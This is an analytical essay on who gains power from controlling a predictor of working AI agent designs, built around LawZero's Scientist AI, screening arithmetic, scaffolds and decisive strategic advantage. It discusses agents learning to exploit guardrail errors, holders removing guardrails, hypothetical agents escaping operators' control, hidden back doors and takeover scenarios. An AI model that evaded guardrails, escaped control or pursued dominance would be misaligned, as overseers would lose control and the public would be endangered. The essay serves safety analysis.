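# The advantage held by whoever controls a predictor of working AI agent designs

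## What a predictor of agent designs is, and who holds it

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over time to reach a goal. For example, a program is an agent if, when asked to fix some software, it reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Agency comes in degrees. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, tie it to how strongly a system's behaviour aims at a goal, how intelligent the system is, and what it can do in the world, which they call its affordances. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

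A predictor is an AI system with no goals of its own that returns the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which a predictor might return 0.05. Weather services already forecast rain this way, but the predictor discussed here would accept almost any factual statement, including one about an agent that nobody has built. For example, the statement could be that an agent with a particular training method and set of tools would do its job, or that it would escape its operators' control.

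Developers now learn whether an agent design works mainly by building and testing it, which costs money and sometimes does damage. Someone with a good enough predictor could discard most bad designs before building them, and might build powerful agents sooner than anyone else. Some people think a careful organisation ought to have that advantage, because it would use the extra time to build agents safely. Others fear the power the advantage would give whoever held it.

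Scientist AI is a proposal for such a predictor. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper, and in June of that year Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller technical account. LawZero announced the paper on July 2.

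### How Scientist AI would learn

Developers train today's chatbots and agents first to continue human text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio's group objects to both steps because imitating text may teach a system human drives such as self-preservation, and the rating step rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. Scientist AI replaces both steps with a different kind of dataset and a strict rule about what training may reward.

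The dataset consists mostly of records of who said what. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim on a Flat Earth Society page that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record reads "the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that...", which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements enter as plain facts. The researchers call this sorting contextualization.

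Training then requires the predictor to explain the records. For every record of the form "someone claimed X", the possible explanations must include "X is true", along with others such as the author's motives. Suppose a company claims that its agent completes nine tasks in ten. The claim may be in the data because it is true, or because the company wanted to impress investors. The probability the predictor assigns to the statement itself, "this agent completes nine tasks in ten", depends on how well each explanation fits the rest of the dataset.

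In mathematical terms the target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after one starts from some initial probabilities and takes all the evidence into account:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context that the asker supplies, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the set of starting probabilities. The prior favours short explanations. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues calculate that ten extra bits of description divide an explanation's prior probability by 2^10, or 1,024. They use this to argue that theories containing a hidden schemer would get little weight. A neural network, which the 2026 paper labels Q, approximates P_n. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, but only more or better data brings P_n closer to the truth. There may be little data on agents unlike any that people have built, in which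 case a well-trained predictor should return a middling probability, which would be honest in the researchers' sense but not much use to an engineer.

Under the rule about rewards, called consequence-invariance, training may never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what happens after it gives its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts Brazil's World Cup results while playing for Brazil, and who could make his forecast correct by predicting a defeat and throwing the game. The rule also forbids the routine practice of choosing among saved versions of a model by how accurate each was in use, but later observations may go into a larger dataset for a new training run. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of its own answers, because those are facts about the world.

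A system with a stake in which agents people build could bias its answers about them. Bengio and colleagues give a theorem that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is C_bad × R_shell, where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C_bad is the factor by which training could raise that share. They cannot compute either number in practice, but they argue that both are small because the harms they have in mind require a long run of coordinated errors, and nothing in training pushes toward coordination. If each of 10,000 critical answers had a one in a hundred chance of the error needed for harm, and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10^-20000. The theorem itself does not assume independence.

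That argument only partly covers design questions. If a holder asks whether an agent is safe and builds it after getting a wrong "yes", that one error can cause harm without being part of a coordinated pattern. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people.

### The use at issue

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI. It could help human scientists speed up research. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks an answer or action when the predicted probability of harm is too high. And it could help people build smarter AI, up to superintelligence, more safely than they could with agents' help.

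This last use would start with the questions of whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. Bengio's group wants a predictor for the job because an untrustworthy agent that helped design its successor might propose code with back doors that its human colleagues could not find. The group argues for building a safe superintelligent agent because people may need one to defend them against a rogue one, which treaties and regulation can make less likely but cannot rule out.

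Engineers would have to break the question of "how" into many small ones about particular designs. The 2025 paper comes close to these in its passage on guardrails, which suggests that Scientist AI could evaluate an agent during its training, propose safer modifications and generate artificial stress tests. Where the predictor's answer was uncertain, it could also help people choose the experiment most likely to settle the matter, which they would then run.

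### A design query from start to finish

A design query is a question to the predictor about whether a described agent would work and whether it would stay safe. The following case and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the 2026 paper.

Engineers at a company describe an agent. It is a language model that they would train by trial and error on programming tasks, with a notes file that persists between sessions, filtered internet access, and a second model that checks each action. They give the predictor this description as the context x, along with two statements. The first is that an agent built this way would finish at least eight out of ten month-long software projects without human help. The second is that within a year such an agent would copy itself to a machine outside its operators' control.

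The predictor can return a number at once from a single pass through the network, or it can work more slowly. In the slow mode a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, the predictor assigns each a probability, and the system averages over them. Say the Explainer proposes "this training method teaches the agent to work around interruptions", and the predictor gives that a probability of 0.3. If it is true, the probability of escape is 0.2, and if it is false, 0.01. Then the probability of escape is

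0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067

or nearly 7%. A real system would sample many such statements. The engineers receive 0.067 together with the statement about interruptions, and perhaps 0.62 for the claim that the agent would do its job.

The explanation may be more useful than the number. It points to the training method, so the engineers change the method and query the predictor again. If the intermediate probability falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the risk of escape falls to about 2%. After a few hundred rounds, and before building anything, they would have design insight, meaning knowledge of which agent designs work, which fail and why.

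The scaffold is the ordinary program code between the predictor and the engineers. It chooses the questions, uses the answers, and runs the guardrail. The engineers asked whether the agent would cause harm, but the guardrail checks for a harm that the system's designers wrote down in advance. It compares how likely that harm is if the answer goes out with how likely it is if the engineers get no answer, using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69. A scaffold with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer and return "noprediction", while one with a threshold of 1 would release it.

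LawZero describes the same steps for a question about making a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of success, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that giving this answer would cause harm, and the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. People choose which harms the guardrail checks for and the threshold for withholding an answer. A guardrail that checks only for toxins would let every agent design through.

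Calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of its premise, so the result is undefined when the premise is impossible. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggested that a guardrail should also reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable. This is a problem for design queries, because any detailed description of an unbuilt agent is improbable as a forecast. The scaffold would need some way to tell a very specific design from an incoherent one. It may be enough to ask what would follow if someone built the agent, rather than how likely anyone is to build it.

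### The holder

The holder is the person, company, state or other body that decides what the predictor is asked, who sees the answers and how they are used. In practice, this means controlling five things. In the simplest case one company controls all five, but they can easily be split among several parties, as in the invented example on the right of this table.

| What there is to control | What control of it allows | Who has it in the example |
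|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers that training fixes inside the network | Running, copying or retraining the predictor | A nonprofit laboratory |
| The computing power | Setting how many questions the predictor can process, or stopping it | A cloud company |
| The right to ask | Admitting or refusing people and topics | A government ministry |
| The record of questions and answers | Reading what others have learned | An outside auditor |
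| The scaffold | Choosing questions, applying the guardrail, routing answers | A developer of agents |

The developer asks the questions, but the ministry can deny it access and the cloud company can switch the predictor off. The auditor never asks anything but can read every successful design. The record matters because the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the only history of what people have asked is the one somebody stores outside it. If the weights sit on the cloud company's machines without good protection, an employee who copies them and has enough computing power to run the copy bypasses both the ministry and the auditor. When control is divided like this, the holder is whichever group can get a question answered and use the answer without anyone else's consent.

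Scientist AI already depends on more than one party. LawZero (2026) announced on July 27 that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system, but did not say who would operate the machines. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, when LawZero launched, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Any of them might want some control over the system in return.

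### How far the work has come

No predictor is known to answer design queries reliably. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves testing of its main assumptions to future work. It states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also assumes, without demonstrating, that a system which learns mostly from records of claims will handle plain questions of fact in areas where its data contain few plain facts. Agent design is probably such an area, since much of the public information about it consists of developers' claims about their own products.

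How to build a first version is also unsettled. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. The 2026 paper rules out starting the real predictor from a language model, though it would accept such experiments as evidence about the method.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the latest report of progress, from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Their first job would be to act as a guardrail, estimating whether an action by another company's AI system could cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. Searches found no published test results from a trained Scientist AI, though LawZero may have unreleased results. A guardrail that worked well in 2027 would be real evidence for the approach, but weaker evidence about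 design queries, because the guardrail would assess one proposed action by an existing system, while a design query concerns the whole future conduct of a system that does not exist.

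## What the holder learns that others do not

If someone builds a predictor that answers design queries well, its holder learns which designs work, which fail, and why, as well as what rivals' designs are likely to do. Other developers would have to run experiments to learn this.

Knowledge of which designs work is the hardest to keep secret. Once the holder sells an agent, customers and competitors can watch what it does and may manage to copy it.

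Knowledge of which designs fail is easier to keep secret than knowledge of which ones work. A company that rejects a bad design before building it leaves nothing for competitors to observe, and it has little reason to announce the decision. Competitors may then pay to build the same design.

Knowing why designs fail helps the holder judge designs it never asked the predictor about. Suppose forty designs are rejected because the model that checks each action learned from the same examples as the model it checks, and so misses the same errors. The holder's engineers can then rule out every other design with that fault, and they know what to fix. Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to give reasons of this sort and to let users question any part of an explanation to get a more detailed one. They conceded that the reasons behind a predicted probability will often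 stay unclear unless the user keeps asking, just as a physicist can guess how water will flow without being able to explain the guess. Each further question takes computing power, so a holder with more of it could get better reasons as well as more answers.

The holder can also ask about rivals. The predictor's dataset would include their papers, product announcements and public statements, all recorded as claims. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that a rival is building design A, 30% for B and 20% for C, and that agents of these designs would manage month-long software projects with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05. The chance that the rival will have such an agent is then

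0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.24

Three quarters of that comes from design B, so the holder would look for signs of B. It could also ask the predictor where B tends to fail. Engineers would ask the same questions to stress-test their own agent, but asking them about a competitor's agent would produce a list of its weak points.

### What a published verdict leaves out

A holder could try to share the benefit by publishing whether each agent it releases has a predicted probability of harm below some limit. The holder would still keep most of the design insight.

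In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor computes, and Q with a tilde over it for what the scaffold releases, which is either that number or "noprediction". The system can also return an explanation with the number. A yes-or-no verdict contains less than any of these. But the holder's machines compute Q every time, even when outsiders get "noprediction", and the holder can store it with the intermediate statements that the Explainer proposed. The guardrail doesn't prevent this, because it acts only when the scaffold is about to release an answer, and someone with access to the machine can read Q before then.

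Suppose a company screens 250 designs with the predictor and sells one agent. The public learns that one design passed, while the company keeps the predicted probabilities for the other 249 and the reasons behind them. Rivals learn that a design of this type works and is probably safe, which may be enough to keep them looking, but they don't learn which designs to try.

If anyone could submit any design to the predictor and get back a yes-or-no flag, a rival would save about as many trials as the holder does, because the screening calculation below uses only those flags. The rival would still not learn the reasons for the flags, and the holder could read every design the rival submitted.

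Developers already keep stronger versions of some released models for restricted groups. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group while offering Claude Fable 5.1 more widely. Such restrictions can have good safety reasons, but they still leave the developer with something that others lack.

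### How much screening saves

A predictor's value to an engineer depends on how often it is wrong. In an invented example, one agent design in 200 works, and the only way to be sure about a design is to build the agent and test it. Without a predictor, engineers have to build and test 200 agents on average for each success.

Suppose 1 in 200 agent designs works, and engineers screen designs with a predictor before running full trials. The predictor flags 80% of the designs that would work and mistakenly flags 5% of those that would fail. Out of 20,000 designs, it flags 80 of the 100 that would work and 995 of the 19,900 that would fail. So 80 of the 1,075 flagged designs work, or about 7.4%. The engineers need about 13 full trials for each success instead of 200, and they screen about 250 designs for each success.

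In general, if p is the share of designs that work, s the share of working designs that the predictor flags, and f the share of failing designs that it flags, then

full trials per success = 1 + ((1 − p) / p) × (f / s)

The result is very sensitive to f because failing designs are much more common than working ones. If the predictor wrongly flags 20% of failing designs instead of 5%, only about 2% of flagged designs work, and a success takes about 51 trials.

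| Failing designs flagged by mistake | Flagged designs that work | Full trials per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.7% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 7.4% | 13.4 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 50.8 |
| No predictor | 0.5% | 200 |

If each trial takes a week and the company runs one at a time, 200 trials take nearly four years, 51 take about a year, and 13 take about three months. The predictor can cut the number of trials by at most a factor of s / f, which is 16 with a 5% false-flag rate and 4 with a 20% rate. Raising s from 80% to 100% would only reduce the number of trials from 13 to 11, while reducing f from 5% to 1% would reduce it from 13 to between 3 and 4.

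The example assumes that the predictor's mistakes are independent, which favors the predictor. If it is wrong about a whole training method, it may flag dozens of designs that use the method, and they will all fail for the same reason. The example also assumes that a failed trial only wastes a week. That is fair for an agent that can't do its job, but an agent that does its job well and then escapes could do far more damage. No values of s or f have been published for Scientist AI, so nobody knows which row of the table, if any, it would come near.

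### How a predictor becomes an agent

The holder may not need to build any of the designs it finds, because a fairly simple scaffold can turn the predictor itself into an agent. Suppose a computing job has failed and the holder wants it finished by evening. The scaffold lists possible actions and has the predictor estimate, for each one, the probability that the job will finish by evening and no other customer will lose work. Say restarting the machine gets 0.55, rewriting part of the code 0.40, and taking capacity from another customer 0.05. The scaffold restarts the machine. If that fails, it adds the failure to the context x and queries the predictor again, repeating until the job is done.

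The predictor never has a goal in this process, since the goal is in the scaffold's question. If someone deletes the words "and no other customer will lose work" from that question, the third action might score 0.95 and the scaffold would take it. This changes one line of ordinary code and leaves the predictor unchanged.

Bengio described this conversion as part of his plan in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 16 April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin recalled that critics had once objected that an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio agreed that the conversion works roughly as they feared. He said that he had overemphasized the non-agentic version in the past, and that an agentic Scientist AI was the next step after the guardrail.

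Bengio's main technical worry was that an agent could learn to get past its guardrail. Any neural network makes some mistakes, and an agent trained separately to reach its goals may find the actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He proposed that the predictor estimate how reliable its answers were, so that the scaffold could reject a question when the estimated reliability was low. He also proposed training the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that developers could keep the agent from exploiting the places where the guardrail was uncertain.

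He also claimed that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety bound would carry over to such an agent. The proof in the 2026 paper does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds, so for now this claim rests on his account of work in progress.

Even if he is right, the guarantee would not cover deliberate misuse, and Bengio said in the interview that someone could remove the guardrail. The 2025 paper had already warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers. Including new observations in each question could also give the system situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The paper lists hostile actors who do this as one way a rogue superintelligence could arise.

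Bengio's group proposed a guardrail run by a second instance of Scientist AI, at least as capable as the first. This could work against an outside user, who sees only what the scaffold lets through, but it does little against a holder who controls the scaffold and can switch the second instance off. The group said that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

The cost of computing power offers some protection. Bengio said that a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but that an agentic Scientist AI would need about as much as the leading models, which is more than LawZero could pay for. A small group that stole a modest predictor might therefore get only a modest agent, but a large company or a government could afford the computing power.

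### What the predictor does not supply

The most serious limit is error on unfamiliar designs. From a middling probability, the engineers could at least tell that the data are thin. However, the 2025 paper describes another way to fail. Training searches for theories that explain the data well, and there is no way to be sure it has found them all. If neither people nor the predictor have thought of the true reason why some type of agent fails, the predictor could be confident and wrong. Bengio expects a system that learns causes to cope better than today's models when conditions change, but nobody has shown this for agent design.

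Such errors are more likely to matter when an engineer searches more designs. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one design in 1,000. If the engineer picks the highest-scoring of 10 designs, there is about a 1% chance that the 10 include an overrated one. A set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one, and it may well get the top score. Bengio's worry about agents and guardrails is the same, except that here the engineer does the searching. A sensible holder would run a small test when a strange design gets a very high score.

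That means running real experiments, which Scientist AI could help choose. The 2025 paper proposes choosing them by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is true. Consider the earlier theory, given a probability of 0.3, that a training method teaches agents to work around interruptions. An engineer could build a small agent with that method, interrupt it, and see what it does. If the theory predicts a workaround with probability 0.9, and its negation predicts one with probability 0.1, the test would remove on average about half of the uncertainty. A test on which both give the same prediction would remove none. To avoid working this out for every possible experiment, Bengio's group would train a network on imaginary experiments. The system would pick an experiment and a theory, then simulate the outcome as if the theory were true. From many such cases,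 the network would learn which kinds of experiment are informative.

These experiments, and the full trials that follow, need chips and electricity. According to The Decoder, Anthropic lists shortages of energy and chips among the things that could slow AI progress, although it thinks a stall is unlikely. A holder with an excellent predictor but few chips would know which 13 agents to try but might not be able to train even one.

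Engineering skill is another limit, since a design has to become working software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more of Anthropic's code, human review of the code became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law: the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If the search for a working design takes 60% of a project and screening makes the search 15 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6 / 15 = 0.44 of its former time, so it runs a little over twice as fast.

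### How much AI research AI can already do

AI agents may loosen the engineering limit, and there is some evidence from 2026 on how far they have done so. In September, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

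Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic derived the ratings from its own records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risk. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and Claude could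 lead a quarter of it without new models arriving any sooner. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Two months earlier, an outside test had examined whether agents could do research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and each paper's original authors graded the result. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. It avoids the weaknesses of earlier tests, which either set narrow tasks with checkable answers or sent AI-written papers to overworked peer reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial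 progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since July.

Some of Anthropic's own results look better for AI. Its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* discusses CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. This is still engineering, since someone else had chosen the question and the method. Choosing what to do next is closer to design insight. According to gentic.news's summary of the report, Anthropic's best model picked a better next step than the human researcher in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

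That last result is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found. An agent can often improve on a person's next step in a project that people have set up, yet make no progress when it has to decide over six days which approach to pursue. A good predictor of agent designs could supply some of the judgement these agents lacked, and the agents could do much of the engineering. A holder with both might therefore need far fewer skilled engineers than a rival does today. But the predictor would have to be good at judging untried ideas, and its errors are likely to be worst on those.

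## When a lead becomes decisive

A holder with a good predictor and enough chips would probably get ahead of its rivals. Every competitive field has a leader, and this usually does no great harm. The holder's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. That lead becomes decisive only if the holder could use the time to do something its rivals can't undo.

### Being ahead, being first and being in control

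Suppose the holder sells the first agent that reliably finishes month-long software projects. Customers build their work around it, and few switch when a rival sells an equally good agent six months later. The holder no longer leads in capability, but it keeps a first-mover advantage in customers and revenue. It can get rich without gaining power over the rival, and a government can still tax it or break it up.

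A lead becomes decisive when it gives its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough to let a project achieve "complete world domination". The advantage needed depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Being able to destroy rivals may not be enough either, since a dominant power also has to survive their retaliation.

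If the owner of a decisive lead used it fully, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The definition covers both good and bad agencies. In the 2014 book, Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

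Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. So a country may have held a decisive lead for several years without creating a singleton. But the lead may not have been decisive, since the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses in 1941 and 1942.

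The economic advantage needed for domination is also larger than it may seem. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than to be overpowered by it. Another participant had argued that a project wouldn't need most of the economy if it controlled a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the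 world, but otherwise saw little reason to expect one.

AI developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, which lowers the multiple they would need. That multiple is still large, so the argument depends on how fast a leader could widen its lead.

### Constant leads and growing leads

In a hypothetical example, the holder and its rival both double their capability every four months, and the rival is four months behind. The holder is then always twice as capable. The absolute gap between them grows, but the rival still reaches every level four months after the holder.

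Now suppose the predictor cuts the holder's doubling time to three months. Screening could do this if it reduced the search for designs from 30% to 5% of each development cycle. If the rival starts with a capability of 1 and the holder with 2, they progress as follows.

| Months from the start | Holder | Rival | Ratio | Rival's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 months |
| 12 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 8 months |
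| 24 | 512 | 64 | 8 | 12 months |
| 36 | 8,192 | 512 | 16 | 16 months |

After t months the rival is 4 + t/3 months behind, so the lead grows by a month every three months.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how it compares with the time the holder would need to make its position permanent. A ratio of 4 is not decisive in itself. Perhaps the holder's agents can finish four-month software projects when the rival's can finish one-month projects, which is worth a lot of money but doesn't disarm the rival. Suppose the holder would need ten months to build defences that the rival could not get through and a reliable way of shutting down the rival's data centres. A constant four-month lead would never be enough, but the growing lead reaches ten months after a year and a half.

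The rival would not go that long without responding. If it got an equally good predictor after one year, both would double every three months from then on. The ratio would stay at 4, leaving the rival two doublings behind, so its delay would be six months instead of eight.

This example assumes steady doubling. When progress itself speeds up, even a constant lead can become decisive. Bostrom describes two projects that each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with one starting six months before the other. For the first nine months, most of the improvement comes from people. The project then reaches what he calls the crossover, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and finishes three months later. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two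 cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens when the one in front passes the top and starts down.

### Whether progress can feed on itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, worked out when AI progress would speed itself up. If AI systems do all of a company's research and its number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research input yields more than one further doubling of software efficiency.

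Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If r is 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. But the AI workforce has just doubled, so this takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long as the previous doubling. A company whose software doubled in efficiency in four months would need 3.6 months for the next doubling and 3.2 for the one after. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so the same company would need 4.8 months and then 5.7. In a second Forethought study from 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden took values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, so they leaned towards acceleration but could not rule out a slowdown.

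No company has automated all of its research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asked how strong the feedback is today, when AI does only part of the work. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. Their condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

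(return to research) × (research gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They estimate that each doubling of research effort has yielded about one doubling of software efficiency, so the return to research is 1. The third quantity is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With these values, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1.

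The researchers then compared this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic has since surveyed its staff, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% a point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point, although not all of those workers were AI researchers.

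Suppose the 9% figure holds, and a predictor doubles the productivity of its holder's research once and then gets no better. The holder would gain one doubling of software efficiency. The better software would raise research effort by about half, or 0.56 of a doubling, which would yield another 0.56 of a doubling of efficiency. The next rounds would yield 0.32, 0.18 and so on. Together these gains add up to about 2.3 doublings, which would make the holder's software nearly five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and then the gap would stop growing. Under this model, the three-month doubling time in the table would not last unless the predictor kept improving or the feedback became stronger. At 15% a point or more, the rounds would not shrink and the total gain would have no limit.

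The feedback may well become stronger, since Cunningham and colleagues note that the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was increasing. The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. At that rate, with no other change, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the condition would already hold. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, and it seems nobody can say with confidence how far off it is.

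Even if acceleration begins, it may cover only part of what a dominant power would need. The researchers think it is more likely at first in work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier fields. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process until the other parts limit progress. But they warn that fairly small gaps in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in what their systems can do in the world.

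### How long leads last now

The four-month delay in the invented example is close to a real one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That is 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier calculated an average lag of three months and 7 points.

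Closed models overtake each other much faster. In the institute's table of scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro after 23 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead in February 2026 and held it for two weeks, then Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Successive leaders were often only about a point apart, less than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these changes may not reflect a real difference.

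The true lags may be longer. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found that the gap appeared almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, as on public ones, though it notes that poor service from the companies hosting open models may have inflated the private result. These measurements also cover only the models that developers have released or let others test. A company that keeps its best system for internal use could have a longer lead than outsiders can see, and whoever holds a predictor would have good reason to do that.

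The lag also differs by field. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October 2026, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is more worrying than the general average because a holder would need cybersecurity skill to disable its rivals' computers.

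Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country took about 49 months to catch up on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Today's lags in AI are at the short end of that range, and they arose when no one had a working predictor of agent designs.

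### What wears a lead down

Rivals often make the same discovery independently. Academic researchers published two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers in British intelligence had known them since the early 1970s. Although the British kept the ideas secret, their lead lasted only a few years.

Theft may be a bigger problem for design insight than for most industrial secrets. A rival that steals a plan for a chip factory still has to build the factory, but a record of several hundred rejected designs, with reasons, would fit in a small file and be useful the same day. Stealing the predictor's weights would be even more useful if the thief had enough computing power to run it. Spying helped several of the countries in Bostrom's list catch up.

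Engineers who join a competitor can take what they have learned with them, such as why a whole class of designs fails, without stealing anything. Bostrom thought this problem would shrink as AI took over the work, because an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. A holder that needed only a few engineers would have fewer people who could leave, though each of them would know more.

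A shortage of computing power limits the benefit of better software as well as the number of designs the holder can try. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is a general rule, a holder that stops adding chips will gain less and less from its newest ideas.

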